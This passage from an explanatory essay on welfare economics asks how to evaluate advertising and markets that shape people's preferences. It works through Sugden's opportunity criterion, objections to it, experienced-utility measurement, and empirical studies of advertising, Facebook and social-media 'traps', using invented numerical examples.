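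Twenty people came to want the car, then changed their minds when they learned how the advertisements worked. Their judgement before the campaign agrees with their later, better-informed one, which is strong evidence that the campaign harmed any of them who bought the car.

The 25 who changed from no to yes and stayed there are harder to assess. Judging by the comparison group, about 6 of them would have changed their minds without the campaign. To learn about the rest, the researcher could give another group only the facts in the advertisements, such as the car's fuel consumption. If just as many of these people came to want the car, the campaign probably worked by informing people. If few did, it probably changed their tastes, and the researcher would have to choose whether to judge by the earlier tastes or the later ones.

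She should also ask people separately whether they are glad they bought the car and whether they are glad the firm persuaded them. Pettigrew notes that someone may be pleased with a choice but still resent the nudge, because he wants to run his own life, even if he makes mistakes.

### What people have said about nudges

Published studies have carried out parts of this procedure. van den Akker and Sunstein (2025), in *Do people like financial nudges?*, surveyed 2,100 Australians about 36 hypothetical interventions in saving and spending. Participants rated how beneficial, ethical and manipulative each one was, and how likely they would be to use it. The ratings were neutral to positive on average, and explaining how an intervention worked did not significantly change them. People preferred interventions that encouraged them to reflect over ones that worked automatically.

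The survey's collaboration with a large financial institution is a limitation, but a more important one is that participants only read descriptions of nudges. They judged the nudges in advance, and may have judged them differently after the nudges had changed their choices.

In experiments by Michaelsen and colleagues (2024), which van den Akker and Sunstein review, a default led people to make more choices that benefited others, but they reported no less autonomy or satisfaction than people without the default. This remained true when the researchers disclosed the default and when real money was at stake. These results count against the idea that people generally resent nudges once they learn of them. However, people may have approved because they liked the cause, and they might be less forgiving of a firm that had steered them towards its own product. People may also react little to a disclosure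 because they paid little attention to it, so researchers need to check that participants understood it.

### Why the answers can mislead

People tend to defend what they have already done. Sugden suspects that most of us prefer not to explain our own behaviour as an error, and a driver who has signed a five-year loan has a strong reason to think well of his car. The researcher could ask buyers the day before they sign and again the day after. If approval rises, commitment is the likely cause, since the buyers have learned nothing new about the car.

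Even a sincere and well-informed judgement can be poor evidence of whether someone is better off. Pettigrew illustrates this with an example he adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and be glad she did not wait, but her later gladness is no reason to nudge her into conceiving now.

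Disclosure can also provoke anger that has little to do with the product. Van den Akker and Sunstein describe how the Dutch bank ING used customers' transactions to identify new parents, then advertised investments for their babies. The public was outraged, but people could object to that use of their data without thinking the investments were bad.

The invented answers allow a rough estimate of how many reversals came from resentment. Of the 22 people who saw the campaign and said yes both before and after it, 4 changed to no after the explanation. The campaign had not created their wish for the car, so resentment is a plausible reason for the change. If the same share of the 45 people who had come to want the car reacted this way, resentment would account for about 8 of the 20 reversals.

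Sugden's objection also applies to the explanation, because it is part of the setting in which people judge. Participants who are told the firm made people ashamed of their cars may answer differently from those who are told it drew attention to a newer model. To check for this, a researcher could give half the participants an explanation written by the firm and the other half one written by its critics. If the answers differ widely, she should not treat either set as people's settled judgement.

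A more thorough campaign would do better on this test, as it would on the agreement rule and the coherence test. If the campaign had also convinced drivers that making people ashamed of an old car isn't wrong, many of the 20 who changed their minds after the explanation would have kept saying yes. Sunstein recognizes this danger and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother.

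Winston would answer no, yes and yes, and so might the reviewer who had no taste for opera at eighteen and later loved it. To tell such cases apart, an evaluator can ask people who haven't been influenced what they think of the method. Many people would agree to take an opera class, but hardly anyone who knew what the Party had done to Winston would agree to the same treatment. A person's refusal to take the class would not show that it was harmful, since some who would refuse might have enjoyed it.

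## Judge the opportunities people have instead of their preferences

A thorough enough campaign can shape both what people prefer and how well off they think they are. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed judging an economy instead by what people are free to choose, whatever they come to prefer. He developed the idea in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*.

A single person has more opportunity if she keeps every option she had and gains another that she might conceivably want. This is in her interest even if her preferences are unstable or inconsistent. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares her to a thirty-year-old choosing a pension, who can't know whether she will later want a world cruise, care for dementia or money to leave to stray dogs. A larger pension is better for her because it will buy more of whatever she turns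 out to want.

### A buyer who changes her mind

Suppose Ruth pays 10 in the morning for a ticket to that evening's play, and would have paid up to 15. By the evening she is tired, and going is worth only 5 to her. The trader who sold her the ticket offers to buy it back for 8. She accepts and stays home.

Without this offer, she would have spent 10 whether she went to the play or stayed at home. With it, she can still go for 10, but staying at home costs her only 2. The trader has improved one of her options and removed none, so an evaluator can say that she has more opportunity without deciding whether her morning or evening preference was the real one.

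But without the trader, Ruth would also have spent the evening at home and would have 2 more. She is worse off by her morning tastes, her evening tastes and any other tastes that favor more money. By Sugden's standard, the trader's two offers still expand her opportunities, because she was free to refuse the first one.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden defends this by treating a person's future preferences as her own, even if she can't predict them and wouldn't now approve of them. When she values future opportunities, she leaves later decisions to her later self. This seems reasonable if Ruth simply got tired, since people often pay to keep their options open. It is less reasonable if the trader sold her the ticket with a stirring advertisement and then spent the afternoon sending her messages about how exhausting the theatre is. He could earn 2 from her every day this way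 without changing her options.

### Why competitive markets satisfy the criterion

People can buy only what others will sell, so an evaluator can't require everyone in an economy to have the widest possible options. *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) therefore states the criterion for people collectively. Supply must equal demand, and the economy must allow people every feasible combination of trades that they might all want to make. The criterion assumes only that everyone prefers more money to less, so it ignores any combination in which someone taking part could have had the same goods and kept more money.

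Suppose that anyone can buy or sell bread at 2 a loaf. We can value each person's side of a trade by taking the market value of what she receives and subtracting the market value of what she gives up. When a group trades among themselves, whatever one person receives another gives up, so these values add up to zero. If each person's value is zero, everyone is trading at market prices, and the market already allows those trades.

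Every feasible combination of trades that the market does not allow has a negative value for at least one person, who therefore has no reason to agree to it. For example, if Ben paid Ann 9 for three loaves that he could buy elsewhere for 6, the trade would be worth +3 to her and −3 to him. The market does not entitle Ann to this deal, and Ben has no reason to accept it.

The only preference this argument relies on is that Ann and Ben prefer more money to less. The usual theorem in favour of competitive markets, by contrast, assumes that each consumer has consistent preferences. It concludes that nobody can become better off by those preferences unless someone else becomes worse off. Sugden also proves a stronger version of his result, which applies to every smaller group as well as to everyone together. When an economy is large enough, only arrangements very close to a single market price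 for each good satisfy this stronger version.

Competition between traders pushes an economy towards such prices. If bread sells for 2 in one street and 3 in the next, a newcomer could offer to buy it at 2.20 and sell it at 2.80. Sugden (2025) explains in *The market as a public space* that traders only need to predict how customers as a whole will respond, so individual customers can be as inconsistent as Ruth. But the result does not show that the outcome is fair, because a market can satisfy the criterion even if some people start with almost nothing to trade.

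### When the producer steers the choice

Under this standard, a firm gets no credit for making people want its product. If the car campaign leaves the price of every car unchanged, the man with the three-year-old car can still keep it or buy the new model. The evaluator avoids the circularity of counting a created want as a benefit.

But the evaluator also misses any harm the campaign does. The salesman who describes a flooded kitchen leaves his customer free to refuse the warranty, and an insurer that starts Mary on its expensive plan leaves her free to switch. A company that launches a new brand of cigarettes even adds an option.

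The standard does capture some of advertising's effects. When the monopolist's campaign raises the price from 6 to 7, buyers lose the option of getting the product for 6, whatever their tastes. Coming to value the product more can't offset this loss, as it could under the moving standard. Steedman's baker also has fewer options after the winemaker's promotion, because he must give up more bread for each bottle.

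Sugden does not treat every price rise as a failure, since one person's purchases often raise prices for others. He distinguishes individual opportunity (what a person can obtain at current prices) from interactive opportunity (what a group can achieve by trading among themselves). If two isolated economies begin to trade, interactive opportunity increases, although some people will face higher prices. The monopolist's campaign, by contrast, raises the price without making any new trades possible.

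An evaluator could try to capture more of the harm by describing options in more detail. Before the campaign, the man could keep his old car and be content with it. Now he feels ashamed if he keeps it, so the campaign arguably took an option away. Similarly, addiction removes the option of being comfortable without cigarettes. These descriptions are accurate, but they make a person's opportunities depend on his feelings and tastes, which the standard was meant to avoid.

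Sugden comes close to addressing this problem in his reply to the economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, who discuss a small German town where a hypermarket opens. He imagines residents who fear its effect on their preferences but can't resist its low prices. The shop might also change its customers' tastes, and those tastes could spread to people who never chose to shop there, reducing their sense of control over their lives. Sugden concedes that he says little about the first possibility in his book and does not consider the second.

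### What fair dealing requires of a seller

The opportunity criterion still limits what sellers may do. Sugden takes it as universally accepted that their offers must not be coercive, fraudulent or deceptive. Lyons and Sugden (2023), in *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, go further and examine sellers who profit from inattention. Some firms advertise a low price and then charge far more than cost for extras such as an unarranged overdraft. Others raise the price each time a customer renews. In a survey for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, only 9% of respondents thought it was fair for an insurer to charge a customer of five years £500 while quoting £300 to a newcomer with an identical house.

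These practices can be unfair even if they raise welfare. In one of Lyons and Sugden's examples, Arthur is a forgetful 85-year-old with a good pension, and Bella is a single mother on a low income who manages her account carefully. Arthur's overdraft charges help pay for Bella's cheap banking. Moving money from him to her might increase total welfare, but his bank has still taken advantage of his poor memory.

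Lyons and Sugden require market transactions to be voluntary, meaning that everyone involved consents and nobody hinders the alternatives they might have chosen. They also propose a principle of mutual benefit, under which people in a voluntary interaction should act so that the others can satisfy normal expectations about what they will get from it, as long as the others do the same. An expectation is normal if most people hold it, could reasonably infer it from their own experience, and are at least roughly right.

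A regulator may also help people notice what they would otherwise overlook. Sugden thinks most customers would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably approve of a rule that makes important clauses prominent. He is more doubtful about the argument that carmakers should be required to sell more economical cars because buyers give too little attention to fuel costs. That argument fails unless the buyers agree that they make this mistake.

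These principles rule out hidden charges but hardly apply to open persuasion. The car advertisements may be truthful, the man consents to the purchase, and nobody stops him from visiting other dealers. He gets the car he expected at the price he expected. He may also have expected lasting pride and soon lost it, but the firm has broken the principle of mutual benefit only if that expectation was normal, and an expectation that usually proves wrong is not normal. A campaign aimed at people the firm can see are vulnerable would be easier to condemn, because Lyons and Sugden's later work also rules out exploiting them.

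Sugden treats it as an ordinary part of shopping that people's preferences can depend on what is for sale. A customer looking for a jacket may form a preference among colours only after seeing which ones the shop has. Sugden concludes that prices should normally be public, so that she can browse without the seller using her behaviour to work out how much to charge her. Public prices don't stop the shop from influencing what she comes to like, however.

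### Fumagalli's objections

Fumagalli (2022) argues in *Preferences versus opportunities* that opportunities are no better a foundation for welfare economics than preferences. One problem is that opportunity is hard to measure. If a carmaker replaces its basic model at 15,000 with one at 20,000, neither the old range of options nor the new one contains the other, so we can't tell which gives people more opportunity. Counting options doesn't help much, because a choice of ten colours may matter less than a choice between a car and a bus. It is hard to say how much options differ without asking what people prefer.

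Sugden can reply that the result about markets does not require ranking such ranges. The evaluator only has to check whether the economy prevents any group from making trades that they might all want. He accepts that this gives a yes-or-no answer, and suggests comparing economies by whether interactive opportunity expands. We can use that comparison to judge the removal of a trade barrier, but not whether the carmaker's customers gained from the change of models.

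Fumagalli also doubts that more opportunity is always good for people. Extra options can make decisions harder or expose people to addiction. Sometimes each person benefits from using a new option but everyone is worse off when they all use it, as when neighbours buy larger cars to outdo each other.

Sugden had earlier replied to the economist Christian Schubert, who made a similar point about excessive choice. In a well-known experiment, supermarket shoppers who could sample twenty-four jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could sample six. Sugden notes that later research did not replicate the finding, and that Amazon and Walmart have prospered by offering enormous choice. This is good evidence that people don't generally dislike choice, but it doesn't answer the objection about addiction.

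Fumagalli's other main objection is to the idea that a responsible person identifies with all her future preferences. Many people deliberately limit what they will be able to do later. Sugden calls such cases exceptional and accepts that the criterion may need amending for them. He also explains that markets serve these people badly because, if someone pays one firm to lock away her cigarettes, another firm will sell her a way to open the lock.

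Persuasive producers pose a further problem for this account of responsibility. Sugden's idea that a person can delegate decisions to her later self is appealing when that self will be older and better informed. But if a firm will shape her tastes in the meantime, she is partly delegating those decisions to the firm. Fumagalli similarly warns that valuing people's freedom to act on unstable preferences may make it harder to object to interventions that exploit the instability.

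These are strong reasons not to use opportunity as the only measure of how well off people are. But Fumagalli's preferred alternative, informed preferences, also has trouble with the case of a customer who knows the odds and still fears a flooded kitchen. An evaluator can reasonably use opportunity as one check among several. If a campaign raises prices or drives out alternatives, that counts against it whatever its customers have come to want. If it doesn't change their options, the evaluator still has to ask how it changed their wants.

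### Freedom to form and revise one's preferences

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between the opportunities a person has and the process by which she chooses among them. Someone may have many options but little chance to reflect on why she wants a particular one. If producers shape preferences, an evaluator could value both a person's freedom to satisfy her wants and her freedom to form and revise them. *Taking psychology seriously* similarly describes Sugden's criterion as a step in the right direction but insufficient.

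Sugden agrees that a sense of control contributes to well-being, as health does, but he sees no need for a separate criterion because people who want more control can choose a more interesting job or an evening class. This argument is plausible when people recognize what they lack, but less so when a firm has influenced whether they see any reason to reconsider their wants.

One way to measure this freedom for an evaluation is by people's exposure to alternatives. Von Weizsäcker argued in 2014 that influence on people's preferences is usually compatible with their autonomy as long as various influences compete and none has a monopoly. To measure exposure to alternatives, an evaluator should count what messages recommend as well as who sends them. Suppose a driver sees fifty messages about cars in a month. Ten carmakers each send four that recommend buying a new car, and other people send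 ten that suggest keeping an old one. No carmaker sends more than 8% of the messages, but 80% of the messages recommend buying a new car.

Another measure is how easily people can leave. For a subscription, one can compare how long it takes to join and to cancel, or count how many people who say they want to cancel have done so a month later. People may still have the taste after giving up the product, though. The man may sell his new car in a day and still feel ashamed of driving an old one. A researcher could measure how long the shame lasts after he stops seeing the advertisements.

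It is harder to measure whether people know they have been influenced, but one can compare what they report with the results of an experiment. In the invented trial, the car campaign accounted for about 38 of the 67 viewers who favoured the new car two months later. If only 12 of the 67 thought the advertisements had affected their answer, at least 26 had been influenced without realizing it.

Telling people about an influence may not free them from it. In a 2013 study by Halpern and colleagues, patients with terminal illnesses chose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when neither box was ticked and 43% when life-prolonging care was ticked. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random and let the patients change their minds, but only two of 132 did. Some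 patients may have had no strong preference, and others may have come to endorse what they had chosen. Because the patients learned about the influence only after choosing, the study doesn't show what they would have chosen had they known from the start.

Exposure and ease of exit have an advantage over asking people whether they approve of their own wants, because an observer can measure them without relying on people's approval. Winston Smith loves Big Brother, but the Party controls what he hears and won't let him leave. The man who learned to love opera could hear other music and stop going whenever he liked.

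An evaluator can't simply maximize either measure. A person who moves from a small town to a large city has more alternatives, but she may be so overwhelmed that she relies on defaults and feels less in control. Compulsory schooling restricts a child's freedom to leave, but it exposes her to ideas her parents might never mention and teaches her how to question them. An evaluator who looked only at how freely she acquired her tastes as a child would miss how much freer she may be to revise them as an adult.

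## Check the verdict against how people feel

Someone can have plenty of options and be free to revise her wants, and still be miserable. An evaluator can check for this by finding out how people feel, either from moment to moment or about their lives as a whole. This might also avoid having to choose whether to judge by people's earlier or later tastes, since a headache hurts whatever the sufferer prefers.

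### Choices, feelings and life satisfaction

Economists usually infer utility from choices, but Jeremy Bentham used the word to mean pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate the two meanings. Decision utility is the value of an option as shown by choice, and experienced utility is the quality of a person's feelings over time while living with an outcome. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

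Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of her life as a whole, reported in a survey. Kahneman and Riis point out that it does not always match how people feel from moment to moment. For example, the mother of a newborn may have exhausting days and still say she has never been more satisfied with her life. Researchers use the term subjective well-being for both kinds of report, so an evaluator has to check which one a study measured.

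### Adding up feelings over time

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, and ask how to combine many moments into a total. They propose three conditions. Adding a period that feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant should leave the total unchanged. Making any moment feel better should not lower it. And replacing one stretch of time with a better one should raise it, whatever comes before or after. They prove that a total meeting these conditions must rank experiences by

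∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v turns each rating into a value, with v(0) = 0 for a neutral moment. If equal steps on the rating scale stand for equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and the evaluator can simply multiply intensity by time. Two hours at 5 followed by one hour at −2 then come to 8. An hour counts the same whether it comes early or late.

People's memories of an experience mislead them, so asking them afterwards how it was is easier but less reliable. In one experiment, participants held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed it to 15°C. The longer trial added half a minute of milder discomfort, yet 69% of participants chose it when they had to repeat one of the two. Kahneman and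 colleagues explain that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among patients who had a colonoscopy (a bowel examination), the length of the procedure had almost no correlation with how bad they later said it was.

People may return to a product that makes them feel worse overall if they judge the experience by its peak and end and neglect its duration. Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is neutral, an hour of gambling feels like a 4 and leaves the gambler restless for five hours at −1. The total is −1, so he would have been better off with six neutral hours. But the average of the peak and the end is 1.5, and he may remember the evening fondly and go back. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglect of duration helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction. This is a conjecture, because their experiments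 used short episodes, none of which mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments.

People's predictions are unreliable too. They underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or hearing it repeatedly. Buyers may also judge a purchase by the pleasure of getting it instead of the experience of having it. An advertisement that shows a family unwrapping a new television encourages this mistake.

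For these reasons, some economists have considered measuring how people feel instead of asking what they would pay for a change. Researchers can prompt people at random times to record their feelings, or use the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one. The day reconstruction method still relies on memory, but only of the previous day, and people cannot easily overlook how long an episode lasted.

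### A new phone

Suppose a woman uses her phone for 10 hours a week and each hour feels like a 6, for a weekly total of 60. An ad campaign for a new model then makes her phone seem slow and dated, so each hour feels like a 4 and her total falls to 40. She buys the new model, each hour feels like a 6 again, and her total returns to 60.

Between the week before the purchase and the week after it, the buyer's experience improves by 20. The gain is real, and it would be sensible for her to pay something for it. But if the campaign had never run, she would have had 60 all along, so the campaign and the purchase together have added nothing to her experience. Galbraith had this pattern in mind when he claimed that production can fill a void it has created.

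In fact she has probably lost. If she waits five weeks to buy the phone, she loses 20 a week, or 100 in total. If she works an extra hour a week to pay for it, and that hour feels like a 1 when an hour with friends would have felt like a 5, she loses another 4 every week. A neighbour who saw the same campaign but can't afford the phone stays at 40, and his loss doesn't appear in the sales figures.

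The phone hours begin and end at a rating of 6, so the evaluator finds no change in them whatever values she gives to a 6 and a 4. But to weigh the phone against the hour of extra work, she needs to know how much worse a 1 is than a 5, which requires the stronger assumption about the rating scale.

A created want can count as a gain under this method. If the new phone really is nicer to use and those hours feel like a 7, the weekly total rises to 70. The before-and-after comparison then shows a gain of 30, and the comparison with no campaign shows a gain of 10. Kahneman and colleagues note that social influence can change how much pleasure something gives, as when people learn to like chili peppers or acquire a passion for opera. Under this method, whoever taught them gets credit for the added pleasure.

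The fall from 6 to 4 may be an overestimate, though. When the woman reads a message from her sister, she is presumably thinking about her sister, not the phone. If the phone's age bothers her for only half an hour a week, she loses 1 a week to the campaign, not 20. A survey that asked how she felt about her phone would miss this, because the question would make her think about the phone. The researcher should instead ask her at random moments how she feels, without mentioning phones, and compare her answers with those of people the campaign did not reach. The questions should continue for several months. If the woman would have got used to her old phone again by the spring, the purchase spared her only the discontent she would have felt until then.

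### Advertising and life satisfaction in Europe

Nobody seems to have run that study on a whole country's advertising, but in *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in national data. They combined yearly advertising spending in 27 European countries from 1980 to 2011 with surveys of slightly over 900,000 people. Respondents said whether they were very, fairly, not very or not at all satisfied with their lives, and the researchers scored these answers from 4 down to 1.

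Michel and colleagues asked whether people in a country became less satisfied after its advertising spending rose. They looked at changes within countries because richer countries may have both more advertising and more satisfied people, so comparing one country with another would reveal little. They adjusted for changes common to all the countries in a given year, for national income and unemployment, and for each person's age, education, marriage and work. In their results, higher advertising spending was followed by lower life satisfaction. The relationship was weakest for spending in the same year and became stronger for spending one, two and three years earlier.

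Their main estimate, based on spending over the previous three years, is a coefficient of −0.097 on the natural logarithm of advertising. They calculate that a doubling of advertising would be associated with a fall of 0.09 points on the four-point scale, about half the difference they find between married and unmarried people and a quarter of that between unemployed people and others. The 0.09 figure is slightly too high. Doubling a quantity adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, so the fall would be 0.097 × 0.69, or about 0.07 points, which is still large for something most people hardly think about.

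The business cycle could explain this result, since firms advertise more in a boom and people may become less satisfied when it ends. Michel and colleagues adjusted for national income in the current year and the two years before, and the estimate hardly changed. They also found no sign that past life satisfaction predicted advertising, which counts against the idea that firms advertise in response to people's mood. But household debt or house prices could rise with advertising and later make people unhappy, and adjusting for national income might not fully account for either.

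There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. The study has nearly a million respondents, but everyone in a country in a given year has the same advertising figure, so it compares only a few hundred national figures. When the researchers left out the countries in transition, mostly former communist states, and split the period in half, every estimate was still negative but none was statistically significant. The results for different media are odder. Spending on newspaper and magazine advertising went with lower satisfaction, spending on radio and cinema made no difference, and the estimate for television was positive but not significant. If advertising makes people discontented by showing them better cars and kitchens than their own, television should have at least as strong an effect as newspapers.

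Michel and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and the pattern across media suggests something else may explain part of the relationship. Their study gives some support to the idea that advertising makes people less satisfied, but 0.07 is not a reliable estimate of the harm from doubling a country's advertising. A more convincing test would compare places that received advertising at different times for reasons unrelated to satisfaction, as the studies of early American television did for borrowing.

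### What people would pay for Facebook, and how they feel without it

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks. The American Economic Association reports that participants needed to be paid an average of $180 to quit for a month. By the usual method, that is a large benefit from a free product. Yet those who quit reported higher subjective well-being. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their later valuations of Facebook fell by 8 to 10% according to the Association, rather than the 14% given by Chicago Policy Review.

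The $180 may partly reflect some participants' failure to foresee how they would feel, as Kahneman and colleagues would expect. But people may also pay for things that do not improve their mood. Those who quit knew less about the news, for example, and many said that they missed Facebook. They also knew that they had quit, so those who believed that social media is bad for people might have expected to feel better and answered accordingly.

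A larger follow-up found that the improvement in mood was small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports two experiments run just before the 2020 US election, when social media may have been more upsetting than usual. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations.

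The evaluator can't subtract 0.060 standard deviations from $180, because the two have no common unit. But the choice of measure changes the verdict. Someone who measures welfare by the payment people would accept to give up Facebook will conclude that it benefits them, while someone who uses mood will conclude that it makes them slightly worse off.

### Facebook with and without advertisements

Those experiments removed the whole product, while *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied the advertisements alone. For nine years, Facebook had kept advertisements out of the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen group of users. The researchers offered 53,083 people, some from this group and some who saw advertisements, real payments to deactivate their accounts. The two groups valued Facebook about equally.

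In their 2024 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the study was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18 a month, compared with a median valuation of $31.95. They could therefore rule out a median loss from advertising of more than about 10% of Facebook's value to its users. They suggest that people hardly mind the advertisements, or that the advertisements help them find things to buy, which offsets the nuisance.

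Users who see advertisements also spend 9.4% less time on Facebook, according to slides by Collis, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Suppose one person sees no advertisements and uses Facebook for 10 hours a week, another sees them and uses it for about 9, and both would want the same payment to leave. The tenth hour may have been worth almost nothing to the first person. To compare their experience, we would also need to know what the second person did with the hour she saved.

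This is good evidence about how much advertisements spoil Facebook, but not about whether they spoil anything else. If the woman with the old phone saw the campaign on Facebook, she would feel discontented when she uses her phone, but she would have no reason to value Facebook less, so her weekly loss of 20 would not affect the result. People in the group without advertisements still saw a few on Facebook and saw them everywhere else, so the study does not compare life with advertising to life without it. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. The company could learn much more by asking the same two groups how they feel during the day and how content they are with what they own.

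### Users who wish a product did not exist

Measures based on payment can go wrong in another way, even when people know exactly how they will feel. A student may stay on a social network mainly because everyone else is on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which college students made choices with real consequences. They estimated the value of TikTok and Instagram in the standard way, which takes other people's use as given, and then accounted for the harm to people who don't use a platform when others do. This adjustment turned the estimated gain from the platforms into a loss. Many active users would have preferred the platforms not to exist.

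Both answers can be sincere, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a student has a welfare of 0 if nobody uses a platform. When everyone else uses it, she is at −20 if she joins, because it takes up her evenings, and at −70 if she stays out, because she misses every invitation. She would have to be paid 50 to leave on her own, and the standard method counts this 50 as her surplus. But she would pay 20 for everyone to leave together. The 50 measures how much worse off she would be as the only one left out, and most of that loss comes from the product's popularity.

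Bursztyn and colleagues think the same may be true of luxury brands, since people without them can seem to have low status. As with the monopolist's campaign, going without the product becomes painful, but here other customers cause the pain, and the firm may have done nothing but sell to them. The study's findings come from students, who may depend more than others on what their friends use. Still, they show that an evaluator can sometimes detect such harm without measuring feelings, by asking people to value a world in which nobody has the product.

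### Wanting things other than happiness

A critic of experienced utility can point out that people knowingly choose things that will not make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. In the first scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while another pays $140,000 but requires work at unusual hours. The two answers usually agreed. When they did not, people tended to choose what they expected to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status.

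The respondents themselves predicted how they would feel, so poor forecasting can't explain these choices. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* similarly describes the research as showing that even well-informed, intelligent people do not always put happiness first. The choices were hypothetical, but we know similar cases from real life. Vincent van Gogh, at least in legend, might have turned down a comfortable and forgettable life for the one he had, even though it felt worse.

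Kahneman and colleagues partly accept this. They apply their method only where a "separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant standard, and they say experience does not cover every human outcome. It probably covers what matters in a bowel examination and may cover most of what people want from a phone, but it covers less of what they want from a university or a religion.

The objection is weaker where producers have shaped the other goals as well. Status is one of the things people choose at the expense of happiness, and many advertisements appeal to it. If a man buys an expensive watch that makes him no happier, the seller can say that he wanted status and got it. But if the seller's advertising taught him to look for status in a watch, we still have to ask whether satisfying a created want is a gain.

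### When the rating scale moves

All these measurements assume that people use rating scales the same way before and after the influence. Kahneman and colleagues state this assumption and admit that it probably fails when someone compares her experience as an adult with her experience as a baby. It could also fail when a campaign raises people's expectations.

Suppose the woman enjoys her old phone as much after the campaign as before, but now rates everything a third lower, so that what she used to call a 6 she now calls a 4. When she buys the new phone, she calls it a 6, but she would once have called it a 9. On her original scale, her weekly total was 60 before the campaign, stayed at 60 after it and rose to 90 with the new phone. That is a gain of 30, although the same answers had seemed to show no gain.

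Kahneman and colleagues think the neutral point can help match ratings made at different times, since people readily recognize a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It would not help here, because zero means the same on both of the woman's scales and only the distance between ratings has changed. The researcher could ask her to rate something the campaign did not affect, such as her morning coffee. If her rating of the coffee also falls from 6 to 4, she has probably become stricter about everything. If only her rating of the phone falls, she may enjoy it less or may have higher standards for phones alone. Measures such as facial expressions or signs of stress might help the researcher tell which.

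Answers about life satisfaction are even more exposed to this problem, because people have to decide what a satisfactory life is. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* lists such recalibration among the obstacles to inferring from these answers how well people's preferences are satisfied. In the European data, someone who had seen many advertisements might have answered "fairly satisfied" instead of "very satisfied" because she had a grander idea of a good life, although her days felt the same. That might still matter to her, but it is a different harm from enjoying her days less for twenty years.

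### When the producer shapes the feelings

A producer can influence feelings as well as wants, and a careful comparison sometimes reveals this. Suppose a smoker feels like a 5 during her first cigarette of the morning and a −2 while she waits for it, and a nonsmoker feels like a 3 throughout. The cigarette improves the smoker's morning, but she would have to spend about 70% of the morning smoking to feel as good on average as the nonsmoker. The evaluator can see this only by measuring the whole morning and comparing her with someone who never took up the habit.

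Other cases are harder to detect because people feel no worse. A landlord may cut back on repairs so gradually that his tenants get used to the damp. If they rate their evenings at 5 before and after, experienced utility shows no loss. Yet they pay the same rent for a worse flat, and might be furious if they saw a photograph from ten years earlier. Here the evaluator would do better to look at what the rent buys, as the opportunity criterion recommends, or to ask the tenants again after showing them the photograph.

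A firm that knows how an evaluator measures feelings can also manipulate the measurement. If a regulator surveys guests as they leave a theme park, the park can raise its ratings by putting the fireworks at the end, without shortening the queues. Asking guests how they feel at random times during the day would be harder to manipulate in this way, because the park would have to shorten the queues to improve the ratings. But it would not stop a firm from lowering its customers' expectations, or from keeping them pleasantly occupied for so many hours that they give up something they care about more.

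Kahneman and colleagues reject the argument that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They see the value of freedom and the danger of abusing power as better reasons for restraint, and they do not conclude from people's mistakes that someone else should choose for them. An evaluator who finds that a phone campaign has left people no happier can therefore deny the firm credit for a gain of 20 without proposing to take away people's phones.

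## Evaluate institutions and markets that form preferences

An advertising campaign reaches people who already have most of their tastes. A labour market or a school system influences people earlier and for longer, and can shape what they want without anyone intending it. Someone comparing two such institutions has to find out how each affects preferences, and may find that everyone's preferences have been shaped by at least one of them.

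### How markets influence what people want

In his 1998 survey, Bowles describes five ways economic institutions shape preferences. They frame choices, reward people in particular ways, affect which norms survive, set the tasks from which people learn, and change how children acquire their values.

Framing is the easiest to demonstrate. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in 1994 that players offered less in both games when they had won their position in a quiz and the instructions described the division as an exchange. Bowles concludes that market settings bring out self-regarding behaviour that people are already capable of. He knew of no evidence that this behaviour continues once the framing is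 removed, so by his own test of persistence, their preferences may not have changed.

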